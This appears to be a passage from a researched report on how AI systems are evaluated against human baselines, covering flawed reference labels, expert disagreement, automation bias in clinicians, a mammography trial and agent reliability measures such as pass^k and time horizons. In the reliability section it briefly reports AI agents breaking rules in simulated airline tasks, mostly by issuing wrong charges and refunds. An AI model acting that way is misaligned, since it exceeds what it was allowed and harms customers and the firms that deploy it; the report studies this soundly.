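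Very similar prints from different people cause far more errors. Duke Law's *fingerprint error rate on close non matches* (2020) reproduces Koehler and Liu's results from a proficiency test taken by 125 fingerprint agencies. On two such pairs, the false-positive rates were 15.9% (17 of 107) and 28.1% (27 of 96). Two pairs are too few to estimate the average error rate in casework, but larger databases make such lookalikes more common. Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, note that a single research group produced much of the evidence on error rates, and that examiners may be more cautious when they know they are being tested, which would make false matches more common in casework than in these studies.

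An examiner's error rate can also differ greatly from that of the whole process. CSAFE (2025), an American forensic statistics centre, describes a test in which examiners made no false positives and only two false negatives when the database search returned the right candidate. But they reported no match for 41% of the test prints, even though the right person was in the database. In nearly all of those cases, the search had not returned that person.

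### Scoring AI against a flawed reference

The fingerprint researchers knew the right answers because they had collected the prints. Most tests of AI on expert work instead rely on experts' labels, some of which are wrong. In *AI Versus Human-Level Performance*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng describes how, if a person matches the labels 90% of the time and a model matches them 91% of the time, researchers can announce that the model has surpassed human performance, even if the labels are unreliable.

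Suppose a panel of doctors labels 1,000 scans as cancer or no cancer and gets 50 (5%) wrong. If those labels are the reference, anyone who reads one of the 50 scans correctly is marked wrong. Anyone who misreads one is marked right, because with only two possible answers they must have made the same error as the panel.

| Who is tested | Errors | Errors shared with the panel | True accuracy | Score against the panel |
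|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect system | 0 | 0 | 100% | 95% |
| Very good system | 20 | 1 | 98% | 93.2% |
| Doctor trained like the panel | 80 | 40 | 92% | 95% |
| System that imitates the panel | 50 | 50 | 95% | 100% |

The perfect system scores the same as a doctor who gets 80 scans wrong, and the very good system scores lowest. The imitator scores highest and appears superhuman, though it is exactly as accurate as the panel.

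If the reference's error rate is known, there is a partial correction. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a formula for cases in which one language model marks another's answers, and the same arithmetic works for a panel:

true accuracy = (score − a) ÷ (s − a)

Here s is the probability that the panel accepts a correct answer, and a is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. In the example these are 95% and 5%. For the very good system, the formula gives (93.2 − 5) ÷ (95 − 5), or 98%, which is right. For the imitator it gives 106%, which is impossible. The formula fails there because it assumes that the panel is no more likely to accept the imitator's errors than anyone else's, and a system trained on labels from similar experts may well share their errors.

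Errors in the reference labels matter most when the systems under test are very accurate. A set of labels with a 5% error rate will usually still rank a system that is 90% accurate above one that is 70% accurate. But it can't show directly that a system is 99% accurate, because a system that matched 99% of the labels would have to share most of the panel's errors.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot answers

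For some judgements, even the right standard is in dispute. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health problems. They trained together for 90 minutes, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy and the likelihood of harm.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated, rather than from differences between raters or inconsistency. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and by a common rule of thumb anything below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists' coefficients ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, so in the lowest case only about 9% of the variation reflected differences between the answers they rated.

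The lowest value was for boundaries, meaning how clearly the chatbot acknowledged its limits. One psychiatrist gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly said it was an AI and not a professional, and marked 92% of the answers 2 out of 5. A second was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be giving therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave an answer a 4, the first gave it a 2 in 96% of cases. Averaging those two marks gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's standard.

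A low coefficient can exaggerate disagreement. If all the answers were about equally good, the raters would have few real differences to agree on, and small differences in taste would account for most of the variation in their marks. That may explain part of the result, but on boundaries the strictest and most lenient psychiatrists' average marks were 1.7 points apart. The researchers had also picked psychiatrists with different specialties and outlooks, so three others might have agreed more.

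Clinicians can agree much better on similar tasks. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.77 among clinicians who rated how safely chatbots handled suicide risk. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes earlier work on the same test, in which clinicians' ratings matched only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the question. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 0.77 figure. *A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (2025) reports a reliability of 0.90 among experts who scored simulated patients on a standard depression scale. Well-defined questions probably account for much of the difference.

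Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity* that agreement doesn't prove an answer is right. But without a measure of agreement, readers can't tell how far to trust the labels. Caban examined 55 papers related to evaluating AI agents, and 26 of them reported no measure of agreement that corrected for chance. The papers were not a random sample, so the share across the field could differ.

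### Adjudication, biopsies and follow-up

The usual remedy for disagreement is adjudication, in which several experts judge a case separately and then settle their differences. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures* describes how three pathologists did this for 240 breast biopsies, in meetings and webinars, to create a reference for a machine-learning system. If three experts each err independently on 10% of cases, a majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. But a vote doesn't help when a case misleads nearly everyone. In the 2011 fingerprint study, 15 of 18 examiners wrongly excluded one matching pair, and none identified it. A panel of three drawn from those examiners would have a wrong majority more than 90% of the time. In discussion, the most senior or confident expert can also end up deciding for the group.

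A biopsy can replace radiologists' opinions with evidence from tissue. This works best for invasive cancer, on which pathologists nearly always agree, and much less well for atypia. Doctors also take biopsies mainly from patients whose scans look suspicious, so biopsies can expose false alarms but seldom reveal cancers that radiologists missed.

Follow-up can find some of those cancers, because patients with a missed cancer eventually fall ill or have another scan. But this takes years, and a tumour that appears later may not have been visible on the original scan. Treatment can also obscure whether the original diagnosis was right. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* used ten disputed breast biopsies from women whose later tissue samples and next yearly mammogram showed no cancer. Those results don't establish whether the first sample contained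 atypia, because most women with atypia would also have had a normal mammogram a year later.

Autopsies can reveal errors that no one suspected while the patient was alive. Brady cites a Mayo Clinic study of 100 patients who died in intensive care. In 16 of them, the autopsy found a major condition that doctors had missed, and diagnosing it might have changed the treatment and prolonged the patient's life. Patients who die in intensive care are unusually ill, so this rate doesn't apply to patients in general.

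No test can settle the psychiatrists' dispute over boundaries the way a biopsy can settle a diagnosis. Researchers could track whether users sought help, but that wouldn't settle whether a chatbot must always say that it is an AI. If a developer adopted that rule, raters would easily agree on which answers complied. Whether to adopt it is a choice about how chatbots should behave, and a developer who averages the psychiatrists' scores makes that choice without stating it.

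## Tests and trials that set AI systems beside people

To test whether an AI system can do a skilled job, researchers usually give the same tasks to the system and to people. The people's performance is called the human baseline. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that machine-learning researchers conventionally treat a problem as solved once a system working alone beats that baseline. The result can depend as much on which people were chosen and what help they were allowed as on the system.

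### One student and 1,500 photographs

For years, the best-known human baseline in AI came almost entirely from one person. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs with a yearly contest in which programs had five guesses to name the main object in each photograph from a list of 1,000 categories. In 2014 Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, practised on 500 images, then labelled another 1,500 and got 5.1% of those wrong. A second person, who had practised less, labelled 258 and got 12% wrong.

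The lower figure became the "human" error rate, and in 2015 Microsoft researchers announced that their program had beaten it, with an error rate of 4.94%. On a sample of 1,500 images, Karpathy's true error rate could have been anywhere from about 4% to 6%, so a gap of 0.16 percentage points was too small to show that the program was better. The choice of person mattered far more, because programs would already have been well ahead in 2014 if the second annotator had been the standard. The categories also included more than 100 breeds of dog, so the test partly measured knowledge that most people never need.

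### From 74 pence a question to $9,123 an attempt

Baselines have improved since then, but unevenly. In 2025 Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 of them and called for researchers to build them more rigorously and report them more openly. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, reports should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI system's.

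Some baselines would fail the first of these requirements. For *Think Fast* (2026), researchers recruited people through their professional networks and collected 733 attempts at problems, 67.5% of which succeeded. They had 31 records of participation but couldn't say how many different people these represented. They also estimated how long each problem takes using only the successful attempts.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 fact checkers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and dropped four who failed attention checks. Participants could use the internet and AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively. Their scores therefore show what people can do with some help from AI, rather than unaided human performance.

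Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) collected an expensive human baseline for *TasteVal*, which tests how well AI models plan machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. They hired 24 specialists who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. The table compares the two baselines, with costs per question and hours per attempt calculated from the published averages.

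| | Online fact checkers | Research specialists |
|---|---|---|
| People | 420 | 24 |
| Working time | About 3 minutes per question | Roughly 75 paid hours per attempt |
| Cost | About 74 pence per question | $9,123 per attempt |
| AI help | Allowed, but not exclusively | A coding agent, but no advice on the experiments |

Jaffe and Sherburn gave people and models the same computing budget and the same AI coding agent to carry out their experiments. At least two specialists attempted each of the eight tasks, and only the best attempt counted. This is a demanding standard, because the best of three specialists, the average number per task, will typically outperform about three quarters of similar specialists. The models' scores are averages over six runs, so they had no such advantage.

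Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline. It could match the specialists' results using less than half as much computing time for experiments (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37), at an average cost of $282. The specialists still did some things better. The strongest first measured how much their results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

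Each task also came with a quick and accurate score, which suited the machines. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and its ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The specialists never attempted this harder version, and they might have done worse on it too.

### Educated adults as the comparator

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The people and the systems would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools, and each system would get a percentile for each of ten mental abilities, such as memory, attention and reasoning.

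A representative sample of adults suits the purpose of Burnell and colleagues, which is to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities. A sample of specialists would show little about what people in general can do. But a representative sample is the wrong comparison for skilled work, where the alternative to an AI system is a specialist, not a random adult. Far fewer than one adult in a thousand is a radiologist, so a system could read scans better than 99% of a representative sample and still be worse than every radiologist. Burnell and colleagues also say that tests of mental abilities can't replace tests of a system in the job it will do.

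The rule that people and AI systems should work under the same conditions is fair if the aim is to compare their abilities. When deciding whether a person or a system should do a job, it is better to compare the system with people working as they normally do, with their reference books, software and colleagues.

### Doctors without their usual tools

In 2025 Microsoft researchers tested an AI system on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Participants had to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. The system was right in about 80% of cases, while 21 experienced doctors from the United States and Britain were right in about 20%. But the doctors were generalists working on cases that would normally go to specialists, and the researchers had barred them from using search engines, colleagues or AI tools. The result shows that the system knows a great deal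 of medicine, but not that it would give patients four times as many correct diagnoses as an ordinary hospital.

The result also depends on which doctors the AI is compared with. In 2025, Takita and colleagues combined 83 studies of diagnosis by generative AI. The models did about as well as doctors who weren't experts in the field, but experts were right about 16 percentage points more often. Many of the studies used models that are now several generations old, so the gap with experts has probably narrowed. Even so, a comparison that doesn't separate experts from trainees would be hard to interpret.

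A trial that let doctors keep their usual resources found a smaller gap. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes how Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors a set of complex written cases. Doctors with their usual reference sources scored 74%, and those who also had the AI model GPT-4 scored 76%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so adding a doctor lowered the score. The researchers suggested that the doctors wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions, but they didn't test these explanations.

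### Office work graded by other professionals

Much skilled work has no single right answer, so someone has to judge it. For *GDPval*, a test from OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years of experience, who had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. These professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations, from law to nursing. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a person's without being told which was which.

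The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work at least as good as the person's in 47.6% of comparisons. The best model tested since then has reached about 74%. The blinding was imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes and xAI's Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. The graders agreed only 71% of the time, even though they spent more than an hour on each comparison.

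The tasks in Patwardhan and colleagues' study take a professional about seven hours on average, but they come with full instructions and all the files, whereas people at work often have to find out what a client wants. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, OpenAI's GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

AI agents do much worse on whole freelance projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 paid projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Evaluators judge whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test began in late 2025 and on 16.1% about eight months later.

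Two tests from roughly the same time compared AI's work on each task with one professional's finished work. AI matched the professionals on nearly half of the tasks in the first test and on one in 40 in the second. The projects in the second test are longer and often need specialised software, which probably explains much of the difference.

Measured success rates also depend on who does the grading. When the same evaluators tried AI judges, the judges gave GPT-5.5 a success rate almost three times the 6.3% that human evaluators gave it. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the actual 3D model was faulty. A judge could find the fault only by opening the 3D model in the right program, a kind of work AI agents still do badly.

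The research group Epoch AI gave AI models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. It graded the results against an absolute standard, as it would grade an employee's work, rather than comparing them with one person's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the October round tested six models on 11 tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average.

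The November round included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Someone may still need to redo a report that meets 82% of its requirements.

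Epoch's standard is the performance it expects of its staff, not a measured baseline. Its employees presumably fall short of that standard sometimes, but nobody can say how often without their scores on the same tasks. A test that compares a model's work with a person's has the opposite weakness, since the model can match the person on a task where neither did well.

### One dangerous output in 55

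Win rates and average scores don't show how much damage a model's failures would do. Suppose a model writes slightly better letters than a lawyer on 19 tasks but gives ruinous advice on the twentieth. Its win rate is 95%, but no firm could safely let it write to clients unchecked.

Patwardhan and colleagues began to measure how serious a model's failures are by asking other experts to rate GPT-5's work on tasks where graders had preferred the person's. The experts most often rated the model's work acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", which covered errors such as a wrong diagnosis, a recommendation to commit fraud or advice that would cause physical harm.

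That 3% is a share of only the comparisons GPT-5 lost. GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons, so it lost at most 61%, and at most 1.8% of its outputs, or about one in 55, were catastrophic failures. At that rate, someone who did one such task every working day would produce a catastrophic failure about every 11 weeks. That would be alarming in a nurse or an accountant, but nobody asked the experts to rate the people's losing work in the same way, so there is no human rate to compare it with.

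A person could check each output before anyone uses it, but this takes up most of the time saved. The professionals needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt at it. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast. Once Patwardhan and colleagues added the time to review each attempt and redo the work when it wasn't good enough, the process was only 1.12 times as fast as a professional working unaided. This estimate assumes that reviewers always notice bad work.

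### Nurses given good and bad predictions

Several experiments show that this assumption is unsafe. In the largest, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University tested 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant viewed vital signs and laboratory results from ten real intensive care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient. Good performance meant high concern for patients who went on to have an emergency and low concern for those who didn't.

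Participants worked under four conditions. In one, they had no AI help. In another, they saw an algorithm's estimate, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care. In a third, the system only marked the data relevant to the patient's condition, and in the last it gave both. The researchers included cases the algorithm predicted well, cases it predicted moderately well and cases it got badly wrong.

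Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) report in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A drop of more than 100% presumably means that participants rated stable patients as more concerning than those in danger. This is consistent with the researchers' report that participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse.

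Most worryingly, participants followed the algorithm's misleading predictions for some patients whom they judged easily on their own, and so lost their advantage over it. These are the patients on whom a hospital might expect a nurse to overrule the algorithm. Participants didn't reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong, and the researchers found no sign that they were being lazy or had deliberately left the decision to the algorithm.

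Marking the relevant data alongside the AI's prediction also made no significant difference, even when the data contradicted the prediction. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) quotes Rayo as saying that the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

An average would hide nearly all of this. The middle of each range is a 60% improvement with good predictions and a 108% decline with misleading ones. If one prediction in 20 were misleading and the rest were good, average performance would improve by about 52%, and the hospital would probably buy the system. Yet one patient in 20 would get a far worse judgement than the nurse would have made alone. On these figures, the average effect would stay positive until about 36% of predictions were misleading.

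The study can't show how often misleading predictions occur in practice, because the researchers chose the cases. Only 12 of the 462 participants were qualified nurses, although the analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience. Nurses on a ward can also look at the patient, ask a colleague or come back in ten minutes, so some would catch errors they missed on a screen.

### Wrong advice and experienced readers

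Experience gives only a little protection against wrong advice. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read mammograms with what they believed were suggestions from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

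The suggestions in that study were simulated, and they were wrong far more often than those of a system in use would be. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reports that about a third of the studies it reviewed also simulated the AI, and that many relied on lay people and crowd workers. People also trust bad advice from other people. In another experiment, wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

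A missing AI warning can mislead people as badly as a false one. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service looked at the same scans with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers found a median of 71% without prompts and 39% with them, so their chance of missing such a cancer rose from 29% to 61%. In the dependence formula from nuclear engineering, this corresponds to a degree of dependence of about 0.45, close to THERP's level for high dependence. The estimate is rough because there were only ten readers, but it suggests that a radiologist who sees the AI's marks first is a much weaker check on the AI than one who doesn't.

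Training may not prevent doctors from being misled by AI errors. In a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those given suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those given error-free ones. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

### A screening trial with 106,000 women

AI nevertheless helped people in the largest trial of this kind. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, as is usual. In the other group, AI software scored the scans first. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that scans with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist and those with a high score went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas.

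The trial avoids several problems of laboratory tests. The women came from an ordinary screening programme, so cancers were as rare as they usually are, and the comparison was with two radiologists working normally rather than one working under test conditions. The researchers also followed the women for interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening and include those that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, and Sánchez gives the number of cancers found at screening.

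| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading. The trial was designed to test whether AI could achieve this without letting more cancers through. The researchers decided in advance to accept the AI-supported method only if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The confidence interval for the change ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the method narrowly passed. The trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

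The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, but the first two rows add up to about 8.0 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2, so most of the extra cancers would probably not otherwise have come to light within two years. Some may be dangerous tumours caught early, which would benefit the women in later years, and others may be cancers that would never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so its results don't show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

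Those extra cancers also raise the measured sensitivity, because they count as successes. If the AI group had had the same total as the control group, 6.76 cancers per 1,000, its interval cancers would imply a sensitivity of about 77%, an improvement about half as large as the published one.

AI misled nurses badly in one study and helped radiologists in another, partly because the nursing study deliberately included bad predictions, while the screening trial measured average results with whatever errors the software happened to make. Some radiologists in the trial may well have missed cancers because the software failed to mark them, but the extra cancers found elsewhere would have outweighed those misses in the totals. Sánchez suggests another reason, which nobody has tested directly. A radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at that spot, but checking a conclusion about a patient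 takes nearly as much work as reaching one.

### Systems that work alone

The Swedish trial is good evidence for the combination of software and radiologists that it tested. It provides little evidence about using the software unsupervised, because at least one radiologist read every scan. Unsupervised use would need its own trial.

Kulveit and colleagues propose three levels of testing. Developers would screen for basic ability with cheap tests of the AI alone, refine the design with simulated users, and test the system with real people before it goes into use. The researchers accept that testing with real people is slow and expensive, and that simulated users probably show too little of the tiredness and bias of real ones. They argue mainly for AI that works with people, but accept that a driverless car needs thorough testing on its own.

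Comparisons on written cases cannot show how a medical AI system performs in the role it would have in practice, and few systems have been tested in that role. One exception looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can blind people with diabetes, and gives its result without a specialist's review. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without the disease, meeting targets set beforehand for the US Food and Drug Administration. It still missed about one case in eight. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many of those patients would otherwise have seen a specialist.

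Test results can also fail to carry over to a new hospital. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial system that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone but its developer had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses hadn't noticed, probably because each of them saw only a few alerts at a time.

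There is even less evidence on more independent AI agents. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* reviews research on systems that plan and carry out several steps themselves. Only two of the 13 reports that met its criteria had tested such a system with nurses doing live work, and none established that such a system could practise on its own.

Hospitals often plan for staff to take over when an AI system fails, which depends on the staff keeping their skills. At four Polish endoscopy centres, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after. The study had no control group, and differences between the patients could account for some of the drop. But if AI did weaken the doctors' skills, a human baseline measured before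 a system is introduced will overstate how well people can take over from it later.

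## Repeated runs of the same task by AI systems

Most tests of AI systems report an average success rate. A system that averages 90% might fail the same tenth of its tasks every time, or it might fail each task one time in ten. To find out which, researchers have to give the system the same tasks repeatedly. This is easier with software than with people, who remember the tasks.

### Succeeding every time and succeeding once

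pass^k is the probability that a system succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that it succeeds on at least one of them. If the system has a probability p of succeeding at a task and the attempts are independent, then

pass^k = pᵏ

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Researchers calculate these for each task and then average them across the set of tasks. The table shows three hypothetical systems that each succeed on 90% of attempts.

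| How the system fails | Average | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task in ten, every time | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Half the tasks, one time in five | 90% | 58% | almost 100% |
| Every task, one time in ten | 90% | 43% | almost 100% |

pass@k suits work in which something can reliably pick out a good attempt, such as a program that has to pass a thorough set of tests. When every attempt takes effect, as when an agent issues a refund, pass^k is the better guide.

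The system in the top row has the highest pass^8, and its owner can learn which tasks to give to a person instead. But running it again never helps. A majority vote over three independent runs would leave its success rate at 90%, while raising the bottom system's from 90% to 97%. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite evidence that agents built on the same model often fail together, so multiplying their failure rates makes a team of them look safer than it is. They would also count it as a success when a system that can't support an answer stops and asks a person, which a simple pass^k score usually counts as a failure.

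Real systems fall between the extremes, with consistent results on some tasks and mixed results on others. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI agents do long tasks, gives figures in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* for OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass^6, the chance of succeeding in all six attempts at a task, was therefore at least about 33%. If each attempt had been a coin toss, it would have been under 2%.

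People can make either kind of error too. The retested fingerprint examiners repeated only 30% of their missed matches, so most of those errors were closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top row.

### Fifteen models, five runs per task

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers who want refunds or changes to their bookings. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

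Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off the randomness in the models' word choice where they could, but the results still varied because small rounding differences in the computers' calculations can change what a model writes.

They then had another model reword each task in five ways that kept its meaning, much as a customer might say "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". They injected technical faults, such as a tool that fails to respond, with a probability of 20%. They also changed the names and formats of the data that the agents' tools returned. After each task, the agent had to state how confident it was that it had succeeded.

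Rabanser and colleagues grouped their 12 measures into four dimensions, which they took from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What it measures | Results in the newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same | Outcomes still vary a great deal |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives faults, new formats and rewording | Close to the maximum for faults and formats, modest gains on rewording |
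| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches success | Better calibration, uneven discrimination |
| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how serious the violations are | Far fewer violations |

Calibration and discrimination are different skills. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. It generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones.

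The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. They calculate the safety score as

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations)

with severity running up to 1. An agent that does something catastrophic in one task out of 100 would score 0.99. If it scored 0.70 on each of the other three dimensions, averaging in its safety score would raise its overall score to 0.77. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat safety as a separate requirement that an agent has to meet whatever its other scores. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, and serious violations were rare.

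### Two years of small gains

Over the 24 months that the models span, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because GAIA's open-ended tasks offer more ways to fail, though they don't rule out other explanations.

Agents that could solve a task often failed it on some runs. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Some agents handled broken tools well but had trouble when a request was reworded, which would be an odd weakness in a person.

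The slow progress in consistency may partly reflect how the researchers measured it. For each task, they took the agent's success rate over the five runs, p, and calculated (2p − 1)². An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. If an old agent always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails the rest, and a new one always succeeds on the first half and succeeds 80% of the time on the others, accuracy rises from 50% to 90% and pass^5 from 50% to 66%, yet consistency falls from 1 to about 0.7. The new agent does at least as well on every task, but its consistency score falls because the measure was designed to be independent of accuracy, so partial progress lowers it. For someone choosing between the two agents, pass^k is more useful.

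Rabanser and colleagues also consider the objection that a capable enough system needs no separate measure of reliability. The objection has some merit, since a system with an average success rate of 99.9% must have a pass^8 of at least 99.2%, however its failures are spread across tasks. But at an average of 90%, pass^8 could be anywhere from 43% to 90%, so the average alone is a poor guide to repeated success at that level.

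The paper lists several other limits. Its two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and each agent ran on a single set of supporting software, which might have suited some models better than others. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. The choice of measures was partly subjective. Running the agents with randomness turned off may also have made some look more reliable than they would be at their most accurate setting.

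Five successes in five runs of a task are also weak evidence of high reliability, because an agent with a 55% chance of success on each run would pass all five about one time in twenty. The researchers compared the models only with each other and didn't give human customer-service staff the same request five times, so the results don't establish whether people would have been more consistent.

Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability applies only to the exact configuration tested, and that changing the model, its instructions or its tools calls for new tests of whatever the change affects.

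### Time horizons at different success rates

METR's main measure, the time horizon, describes how success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time. It describes the difficulty of the tasks rather than the model's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

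METR gives each model about 230 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, with several attempts at each. It then fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks lengthen. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate p:

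horizon(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, is a good example because METR has published a detailed analysis of its curve. The model had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. METR puts its 80% horizon at 1 hour 16 minutes after an adjustment that added 9%, which implies an original figure of about 1 hour 10 minutes. METR has since measured stronger models, including Claude Mythos Preview, but warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

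When p is 80%, 1/p − 1 is a quarter, so the slope is the natural logarithm of 4 divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two horizons. That gives 1.386 ÷ 2.329, or 0.595. The table uses this slope to extend the curve. For comparison, the last column uses the constant-risk model that Toby Ord applied to AI agents in 2025, with the same 50% horizon.

| Success rate | METR's curve | Constant risk per minute |
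|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes | 3 hours 51 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds | 10 minutes |

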